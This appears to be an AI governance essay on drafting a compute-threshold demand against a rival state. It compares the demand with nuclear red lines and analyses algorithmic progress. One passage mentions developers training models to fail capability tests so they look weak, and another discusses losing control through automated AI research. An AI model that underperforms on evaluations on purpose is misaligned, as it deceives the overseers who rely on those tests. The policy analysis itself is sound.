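| Demand | Value kept (B) | Cost of giving way (H) | Damage the coercer must threaten (D) |
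|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling above the frontier | 90 | 5 | more than 30 |
| Freeze | 75 | 15 | more than 80 |
| Rollback | 50 | 30 | more than 160 |

An attack on the AI program alone can do at most 100 in damage. With these values, a ceiling or a freeze might work, but the coercer would have to threaten things outside the program or raise the target's trust to secure a rollback.

### What counts towards the total

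A compute limit needs a common unit for counting operations. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, with 8-bit and 4-bit ones. If the limit counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, a developer could perform twice as many operations by switching from 16 bits to 8. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The American texts count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't stay under their thresholds by switching to integers.

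The demand would also have to define a training run. Scher and colleagues define it as any process that adjusts a model's parameters by learning or search. This includes pretraining (the long first stage on huge amounts of text), fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. Epoch AI uses the term more narrowly, for the final run without the experiments that lead up to it. The choice of definition can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but thought it likely that GPT-5 took more once the experiments were included.

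In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at problems takes about two operations per parameter for each token, like any other inference, and learning from them takes about six more. Only the learning changes the model, but it requires the attempts, many of which the developer discards.

Generating synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, doesn't change any parameters, so it seems to fall outside Scher and colleagues' definition of a run. Their treaty would still control it, because any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative compute total. Kumar and Manning put it in a separate category with inference.

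Distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, is even harder to write a rule for. The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the rule added all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total, every small model with a very large teacher would be over the limit. If it added none, a developer could use an existing 10^27 FLOP model to train a series of strong successors that all stayed under the limit. The teacher might even belong to one of the coercer's own companies, which sell access to their models.

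A developer could also stop a run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save the parameters and continue the next month under another name, or train several models separately and merge them. The remedy is to count all the training that went into the finished parameters, however many sessions, sites or companies shared the work. SB 53 partly does this, since its total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues' definitions contain no rule for adding up successive runs, so on a literal reading a developer could train an old model repeatedly, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time.

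### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer under a limit of 10^26 FLOP pretrains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 30 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 10 trillion of them. For the synthetic part of the pretraining text, the developer had an older model with a trillion active parameters write 20 trillion tokens and kept the better half.

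A narrow rule would count only the operations that adjust the new model's parameters, while a broad rule would also count those that generate its training data. The totals below are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Calculation | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts | 2 × 200 billion × 30 trillion | not counted | 1.2 |
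| Reinforcement learning, updates | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Data generation | 2 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion | not counted | 4.0 |
| Total | | 7.2 | 12.4 |

The developer is 28% below the limit under the narrow rule and 24% above it under the broad one. To comply with the broad rule, it could cut the generated text from 20 trillion tokens to 8 trillion. If the rule also included the older model's own training, say 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be more than twice the limit, even though each model's training run alone was below it.

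The narrow rule leaves out about 40% of the compute in this example and, more seriously, sets no limit on the compute it leaves out. The developer could use 10^27 FLOP to generate and filter better data, and its official total would remain 7.2 × 10^25. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, a narrow limit would cover less and less of what makes a model good.

The broad rule is therefore the better one for this purpose, but it brings back some of the vagueness that a number was supposed to remove. For example, if a company trains on answers its chatbot gave to customers, it is unclear whether producing those answers counts as generating training data. If the rule counted all such answers, ordinary business could push a model over the limit. If it counted only text that the company generated for training, the coercer would again have to judge the company's purpose.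 A workable compromise might be to count whatever ends up in the training data, plus anything the developer produced in the same batch and discarded.

### Models already above the line

A demand that covers only new training runs lets the rival keep the models it has already trained. The coercer could insist that the rival delete them, but the rival could hide copies. The coercer could instead ban their use, but that would be hardly easier to verify and would interrupt services that people depend on. Or it could allow their use and limit their further development.

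Scher and colleagues take the last course. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many had publicly released parameters, which no government could recall. A ban can still cover large modifications to these models, because those take a lot of computing. The limit of 10^23 FLOP would have affected the further training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. Rounded estimates of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1 imply that this training took several times the limit.

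If a demand with a limit of 10^26 kept the same proportion, it would allow 10^25 FLOP of further training on each older model. For GPT-6 Astra, that is about a hundredth of the compute used in the original run, whereas the step from V3 to R1 took something like a fifth of V3's. The allowance would cover repairs and minor updates but probably not a new generation. It would have to apply to the total of all later training, so that a developer could not use it again every month.

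Unless the coercer forbids it, the target could train new models on the outputs of its older ones, and so transfer some of its largest models' ability to ones that comply with the threshold. Developers would understand a ban on this well enough, but an outsider would have trouble noticing a breach.

Sparing finished models also gives the rival a reason to finish quickly. If it learns on Monday that the limit applies from Friday, it will put every chip it has into the current run. The demand therefore has to take effect at once and cover work in progress. Even then, a run planned for 10^27 FLOP that stops at 4 × 10^26 leaves a usable model, since developers save the parameters at intervals. The simplest solution is probably to treat that saved version as an existing model, with the same small allowance for further training. This rewards the rival for starting early, but the alternative is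 to demand another deletion that nobody can confirm.

### More computing at inference

Even a broad and carefully drafted training limit does not restrict inference, and more inference can improve a finished model considerably. A model can work through a long chain of intermediate steps and correct itself before it answers. It can also attempt a problem many times, and if a program can recognise a correct solution, only one attempt has to succeed. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, and much less well for a political forecast or a business plan.

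For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives GPT-6 Astra 43 points on its general index at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest. The parameters are the same at both settings, so a training limit would treat the two as one model. For a related reason, when Epoch AI compiled its list of large models, it would not infer the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their scores, because heavy use of inference had raised those scores.

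The gains taper off. Astra gets nine of its fourteen extra points between low and medium effort, and only five from all the higher settings. On this evidence, inference supplements training more than it replaces it, at least within the settings OpenAI offers. But a government could use much more compute on inference than a commercial customer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that can complete a 10^26 run in about a month can perform more than twelve times as many operations in a year of inference.

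A developer could use some of that work in training. It can have a model use an enormous amount of compute on hard problems, keep the correct solutions, and train a successor to produce them directly. The narrow counting rule would include only the final training. The broad rule would also include the search for solutions, which is another reason to prefer it.

A coercer might also want to limit inference, but customers pay for inference, and a tight limit on it would remove much of the value that makes a training limit acceptable. Scher and colleagues expect that inference controls would have to be more invasive than training controls, and they designed their treaty to preserve the use of existing models. A coercer who takes the same view must accept that a rival can comply in full and still become more capable by using more compute for inference.

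### The demand written out

With these choices made, the message to the rival might read:

> From today, nobody on your territory, and no company of yours abroad, will train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations in total. The total includes all operations, in any number format, that adjust the parameters of the model or of earlier versions it builds on, or that produce data or attempts for the model to learn from. Splitting the work between runs, sites or companies does not change the total. Any run already past the limit stops now. You may keep and use existing models above the limit, but you may not train any one of them with more than 10^25 further operations, or train new models on their outputs. You may run all permitted models as much as you like. While you keep to these terms, we will not attack your AI program.

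A competent engineer could apply this text to most real decisions, but could not do so with "stop seeking superintelligence". The text also avoids nearly all arguments about motive. Scher and colleagues achieve something similar with a clause that treats any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

Their treaty also has a technical body that can interpret the rules and grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. A government under attack would have to take doubtful cases to the attacker instead. If it got no answer, or one it didn't trust, its developers would have to plan each run to stay below 10^26 under the strictest way of counting. In the worked example, where that count includes the older model's training, they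 would have to cut the project by more than half.

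## Why nuclear weapons offer clearer lines than AI does

A rival might comply fully with a limit on training compute and still build something dangerous. Meeting the declared end state should remove the danger, so the line has to track the danger fairly closely. People who look for such lines in AI usually start from nuclear weapons, where hostile governments have argued for more than half a century over limits measured in kilograms and percentages. But some of the nuclear lines are more arbitrary than they look.

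### Kilograms, percentages and a treaty

A state cannot make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Because the two isotopes have very similar properties, enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235, is difficult and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics*, calls it the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the irradiated uranium. Both routes require industrial plants that few countries have.

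Governments discuss enrichment using a handful of percentages. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven of them uranium-235, and removes uranium-238 until it reaches a given level. The table shows roughly how many atoms would remain, and what share of the work needed to reach 90% the plant would have done. Engineers measure that work with the function V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. They multiply mass by V for the product, the waste and the starting material, then add the first two results and subtract the third. The work figures assume that the product contains a fixed amount of uranium-235 and that the waste is still 0.3% uranium-235.

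| Share of uranium-235 | What the level marks | Atoms left of 1,000 | Work done towards 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Iran's limit under the 2015 nuclear deal, within the range for ordinary reactor fuel | 190 | 59% |
| 20% | Start of "highly enriched" uranium | 36 | 89% |
| 60% | Level Iran reached in 2021 | 12 | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons-grade | 8 | 100% |

These enrichment levels are points on a continuous scale. Uranium does not change abruptly at 20%, although a bomb becomes larger and less practical as enrichment falls. A state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done more than half the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade.

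The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, measures amounts of nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In mid-2025 it estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

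The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections that are frequent enough to stop anyone from diverting that amount of nuclear material between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often assume. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, and it is not a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. It also does not limit how much a state may own.

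The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which covers five countries. All other members promise not to make or acquire such devices and accept inspections, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. An explosive test makes a good dividing line because it either happens or doesn't, and seismometers on other continents can detect it. Wildeford and Delaney add that for countries outside the five, building a weapon is itself the red line, and is clearer and more visible than some forms of advanced AI development.

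### Where the nuclear lines blur

In practice, a state can go most of the way to a bomb without breaking the treaty. The plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. Reprocessing began in the American bomb program. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, scientists later found civilian uses for it amid fears that cheap uranium would run out. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that American officials worried about this overlap from the start. In 1963 an intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Five years later, the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed civilian programs would be the closest to a bomb.

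The treaty deals with the overlap by banning weapons and leaving the production of fissile material legal under inspection. Japan has no weapons program but owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium (over 5,000 significant quantities), most of it stored abroad. Specialists call this nuclear latency, meaning the capacity to build a bomb without having built one.

Some states have approached the line on purpose. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran enriched uranium past the deal's 3.67% limit in 2019, then to 20% and 60% in 2021, without a known decision to build a weapon. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues, warns that an explicit red line can lead to this because an opponent can safely come right up to it, while a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away.

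Even explosive tests don't always show whether a state has nuclear weapons. India set off a device in 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, while South Africa built six bombs without a full-scale test.

Nuclear technology is easier to limit than AI because every route to a bomb requires a scarce material that inspectors can weigh, and because everyone would recognise the finished bomb. Neither advantage depends on a clean division between civilian and military activity. If a state keeps enriching uranium to 60%, others may be unsure whether it intends to build a weapon, but they know what kind of weapon it would be.

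### Two obstacles to limiting a technology

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain more generally why states manage to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, where and how states deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

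Each property creates a different problem for an agreement. If observers cannot tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart, the parties need closer inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, inspectors checking one thing will also learn about many others, including military weaknesses and trade secrets. The agreements in the data follow the pattern below.

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
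|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Fewest obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements with little or restricted inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970) |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but governments could tolerate inspectors because the technology has few uses. West German officials feared in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspections to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concern about inspections exposing the rest of their armed forces. They also wanted Moscow to be able to confirm that they were not building a bomb, since this would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

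The superpowers found it easier to limit weapons they could tell apart from civilian technology. In 1964 they failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos and space rockets were on large, well-known launch pads. The United States could therefore drop its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Anti-satellite weapons grew harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft as spacecraft gained the ability to meet and dock, because a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

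Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies in 29 cases, since several changed category over time. They coded 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. The count deserves some caution because they did the coding themselves and relations between the superpowers changed over the same decades. The missile and space cases are more persuasive because the technology changed while the main parties stayed the same.

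### Where AI falls

AI belongs in the dead zone by both criteria, as Vaynman and Volpe argued in 2023 and again in their 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Military and civilian systems can use the same models, and a developer could retrain a civilian model for military use, or the reverse, in hours. Autonomous weapons also lack some of the features that used to identify weapons, such as crew compartments. AI is also spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. To check how a state uses a model, inspectors might need its algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which few governments would show to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI", at least for large general-purpose models.

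Their evidence bears on AI only indirectly. The 2023 study left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons. They later described AI as an enabling technology of this kind, so their conclusion about it is an extrapolation from drones, satellites and cyber weapons. The extrapolation seems reasonable, but none of their cases involved limiting a general-purpose input.

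A compute ceiling applies to commercial chatbots and military planning systems alike, so nobody has to find out what a model is for. This removes much of the difficulty that puts AI in the dead zone. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. That criticism is fair for proposals to limit "AI weapons", but less so for a compute ceiling, because compute is one of those inputs and can be counted.

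The nuclear treaty lets a country keep its power stations, whereas a ceiling on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, rules out the most advanced civilian models along with the military ones. The target gives up more, so the coercer has to threaten more damage or earn more trust. An observer no longer has to tell civilian runs from military ones, but still has to tell one large training run from several small ones, or from inference on the same chips.

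In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose creating the missing distinction through policy. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military AI to carry watermarks or run on separate hardware. The missile precedent suggests this could work, because decisions about deployment separated missiles from space rockets, though nobody made those decisions for the sake of arms control. But the method would help little against a rival's bid for superintelligence, since a company might build the dangerous system as an ordinary commercial product.

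### A measured capability

The most direct line would prohibit specific capabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible treaty rule under which a finished model would have to score below some threshold on tests of AI research, and code could make up no more than 5% of its training data. A capability limit tracks the danger more closely than a compute limit does. Better algorithms would not weaken it, because a model with a prohibited capability would break the rule whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train.

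Nobody can measure the score until the model exists, and by then the rival has the parameters. The limit on code avoids this problem because it applies before training, but it again limits an input, and rather loosely. In a training set of 50 trillion tokens, 5% is still 2.5 trillion tokens of code.

It is also easier to show that an AI model has an ability than that it lacks one. Solving a problem demonstrates the ability, but a model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or lacked the right tools, or because the developer trained it to fail. Testers can reduce this doubt by trying to train the ability into the model, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* accepts that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A developer under a capability limit also wants its model to look weak, whereas a state that tests a nuclear bomb usually wants others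 to believe in its capability.

Finally, a model's abilities can grow after training ends, because a developer can add tools, train it a little further or let it compute for longer. If the limit were 50 points on the index where GPT-6 Astra scores between 43 and 57, the same parameters would comply at the lowest effort setting and exceed the limit at the highest. The target could pass an inspection and raise the setting the next day, so a coercer that knew this would have little reason to treat the result as final.

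### Fully automated research

MAIM's main candidate for a red line is what its proponents call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from researchers' current use of AI as an aid. They consider recursion the most plausible way for one state to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and also a plausible way to lose control of the result. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own.

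The idea has support beyond MAIM. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed forbidding AI from improving itself or other AI unless people explicitly approve the work and take part in it. Unlike a capability score, this line concerns something people do that a government could forbid.

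A line drawn at "fully" automated AI research is unclear because developers already use AI to write code and run evaluations, and each extra task they hand over is a small step. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Real projects would gain less, because experiments also need chips and time. Still, a laboratory at 99% would not have crossed the line, and it could stay on the permitted side by paying someone to approve whatever the AI proposed. The scientists set a stricter requirement, human assistance as well as approval, but do not specify how much assistance is enough.

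Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem" in which a rival can advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war. A reply beneath their article defends recursion as a red line because it would probably take months, and because spies could notice it and saboteurs could disrupt it. MIRI's David Abecassis fears that it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. They add that if this leaves too little time, the same monitoring could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

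AI researchers are also divided over red lines. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the group split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

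One problem was how to specify a red line for AI. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the abstract risk behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but people fear something closer to "autonomous self-improvement", which is hard to measure. Others doubted that anyone could verify or enforce such a rule without intolerable surveillance. Timing was also a worry, because a line set too early blocks useful work and one set too late does nothing. A former researcher at one of the companies called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is partly an advantage in an end state, because a target under attack may prefer a crude rule to the attacker's judgement.

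Almost all of the participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. But 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research models for internal use, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone had crossed a threshold.

The interviews are more useful for understanding why researchers disagree than for estimating how common each view is. Only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random. They used an AI system, Claude, to classify the answers on red lines, and left out people whose view was unclear.

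### Whether there is a threshold at all

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the arrival of superintelligence will offer a clear line. He expects it to come in many small steps over a fairly long time, and unevenly, with some fields far ahead of others. Biology and strategic decisions may be too complex for even a very intelligent system to master quickly, and new discoveries still need testing and manufacture. There would then be no obvious point at which to attack, and neither side would face a moment of total defeat. Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that they invest in intelligence gathering, steady AI progress and resilience.

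Mazarr had criticised MAIM along similar lines with two RAND colleagues in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja responded to the critics that September. They maintain that recursion is a specific activity worth deterring, and that if it works, the state that starts it could leave its rivals far behind. The disagreement is therefore largely about how AI research would progress once people were no longer doing it. Mazarr allows that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion, and a successful recursion would be a good candidate.

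Neither view helps a coercer much in choosing an end state. If Mazarr is right, no line separates safe from dangerous AI, though there is also less reason to start a war. The line Hendrycks and Khoja describe, if it exists, lies close to the danger and inside a company's own research process. A target that promised to keep people in charge of its research would find it very hard to prove that it was doing so.

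### A level of compute

Compute comes earlier in the process and is easier to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that treats compute as the counterpart of fissile material, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, while algorithms and data can be easily shared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that advanced chips, like nuclear material, have both civilian and military uses and require a lot of capital to produce. A limit on training compute also handles small steps better than the other candidates do. However slowly a developer approaches a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the cumulative total is always either above or below it.

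A lump of plutonium below its critical mass cannot explode. Compressing the metal lowers the critical mass but doesn't eliminate it. Training compute has no known threshold of this kind. If the removable part of a model's error shrinks as C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, a run 10% above the limit has only about 1.4% less removable error than a run at the limit. Some abilities may appear more suddenly than this gradual decline suggests, but the dangerous ones need not all appear at the same level of compute.

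A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium has enough for roughly one bomb and must divert as much again for the next. But a developer that completes one forbidden training run can copy the model's parameters as often as it likes, and only its supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Both works on the nuclear analogy note that model parameters have no equivalent among fissile materials. Inspectors can tolerate small errors in a plutonium count because the missing material would make at most a small arsenal, whereas missing a single training run could defeat the purpose of a compute limit.

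Uranium also doesn't become more enriched in storage, but a model can become more dangerous after its training ends if it gets better tools or runs longer inference. A training-compute threshold doesn't count either of these, so the model would still comply.

### Whether an agreed number can do instead

Several of the numbers used in nuclear practice are also partly arbitrary, which is somewhat encouraging for compute thresholds. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the IAEA should cut its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kg. Moore explains that a change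 is politically difficult because halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of money. The values for uranium date from at least 1980.

An arbitrary number can last for decades, even when experts think it is wrong. If both sides treat it as a focal point, they can also use it to tell whether a rule still holds. Everyone could see when Iran enriched uranium beyond the 3.67% limit, although there was no physical reason to set the limit there rather than at 4%.

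But the nuclear treaty prohibits bombs, which states can recognise without a number, and the significant quantity only sets the pace of inspections. If that figure is too high, inspectors may come too seldom, but a state that builds a weapon has still broken the treaty. A compute ceiling would have no such prohibition behind it, so a rival that built something dangerous with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the ceiling, would have complied. A ban on superintelligence could not serve as that prohibition, because the two governments would again be arguing about what the word means.

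The numbers in the 2015 deal were also based on a calculation. Along with the 3.67% limit, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. American officials chose the combination so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. Physicists could calculate how changing each limit would affect that time, so negotiators could have raised or lowered any one of them somewhat and adjusted another to compensate.

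No one can yet do that calculation for training compute. It would require knowing how much compute a dangerous system needs, then working out how long a rival would take to get there from 10^26 FLOP. A coercer could choose a low ceiling to allow for this uncertainty, as MIRI does with 10^24, but it would then be demanding much more from the target. Even a good estimate would go out of date, because the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls whenever someone finds a better way to train. By contrast, the formula for the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium to 90% has not changed since 1945.

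## How algorithmic progress erodes a fixed threshold

A compute ceiling limits only one of the two things that make a model good. The other is method, which covers network design, the choice of training text and how a developer divides compute between a bigger model and more data. As methods improve, a rival can build more capable models while staying under the ceiling. The demand stays useful for longer if methods improve slowly.

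### Effective compute

Researchers put hardware and method on one scale by asking how much compute an older method would have needed to produce the same model. The answer is the model's effective compute. If training becomes g times more efficient every year, then t years after the demand

effective compute = physical compute × g^t

Suppose g is 3. After four years, g^t is 3^4 = 81, so a run at the 10^26 FLOP ceiling yields a model that would have taken 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP when the rival first complied. To hold capability constant, the coercer would have to cut the ceiling by the same factor, to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. These figures depend heavily on g.

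| Yearly gain g | What a 10^26 run is worth after four years (FLOP, by the starting methods) | Ceiling that would hold capability constant (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^30 | 10^22 |

In the last row, the ceiling would have to fall to a level that 16 H100s can reach in about a week.

GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train. A country that committed in December 2026 to keep its training runs to 10^26 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra's capabilities without breaking that commitment in early 2030 if g is 2.1, in early 2029 if g is 3, and within a year if g is 10.

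### How fast training has become cheaper

The usual estimate of g comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to match an older model halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. MIRI rounds this to 3.

Some of the progress came in large steps. Ho's team estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a one-off gain of about 7.2 times, or nearly two years of average progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as attributing a 60-fold gain to the change from the previous design. Estimates for single innovations seem to depend heavily on what is being compared.

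In the historical record, newer models were usually also bigger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. Whitfill, in a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that correcting for this may cut the total gain by about a factor of ten. Ho's total was a factor of 22,000, and a tenth of that over eleven years is a factor of about 2 a year. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

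Other evidence suggests that g has risen since 2023. MIRI wrote that the more recent trend appeared to be "much faster" than 3, but gave no number. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models also cost much more to run. If a coercer had relied on the historical average, that change alone would have shortened its ceiling's useful life by about two years.

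### Gains that grow with scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method helps small and large runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer from the older LSTM (a design that processes text one token after another), reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the factor of 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total stayed below 100, far below 22,000.

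Larger runs accounted for most of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at one level of error and 29 times at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to typical 2023 training runs of about 10^22 FLOP, the advantage was 352 times. Hoffmann's 2022 finding on how to balance model size and data added a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and improvements that work equally well at any scale added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360 times over eleven years, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from improvements that depend on scale.

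Small developers gained much less than large ones, but a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is too high to limit a rival's gains in the same way. At 10^16 FLOP, training may have become only about 20 times more efficient over the decade, but that is a tiny run by any current standard. Gundlach and colleagues found the gain of more than 3,000 times at about 10^22 FLOP, which is MIRI's lowest threshold, and a 10^26 run is ten thousand times larger. A rival held at 10^26 would therefore benefit fully from another innovation like the transformer and miss only those improvements that start to help above the ceiling.

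Scale affects the timing of this erosion. Some measured progress comes from running a known method on increasing amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. A fixed compute ceiling stops that kind of growth.

By their accounting, a ceiling of about 10^22 FLOP imposed just after the switch to transformers would have lost at most a factor of about ten by 2023 (3.7 × 2.6). One imposed just before the switch would have lost a further factor of 352. A ceiling may therefore hold up well for years and then lose most of its value when one paper comes out, a risk to the coercer that a yearly average hides.

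These numbers are uncertain, partly because the figures for 10^22 FLOP rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion on each token. Gundlach and colleagues also did not experiment with training data, and their study ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

### Whether a ceiling would slow the research

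Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. If the best improvements help only at large scale, a developer needs a lot of compute to use them and may also need it to find them, because a method that would greatly improve a large model can show little benefit in a small trial. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research and expects it to become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

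The demand caps the size of each training run but lets the rival keep its chips. In a year, a company with 100,000 H100s can complete one run at the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and more than a thousand experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. It can also repeat its most promising experiments at any size up to the ceiling. The only methods it cannot test are those that need more than 10^26 FLOP to show a benefit, and the cap would prevent it from using those anyway.

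Much algorithmic research needs far less compute than that. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that developers could have produced about half of them even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. He also found that the compute requirements of the more demanding innovations were doubling every year, so a strict cap on chips might slow research more in future than it would have in the past, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP on single runs would hardly affect it.

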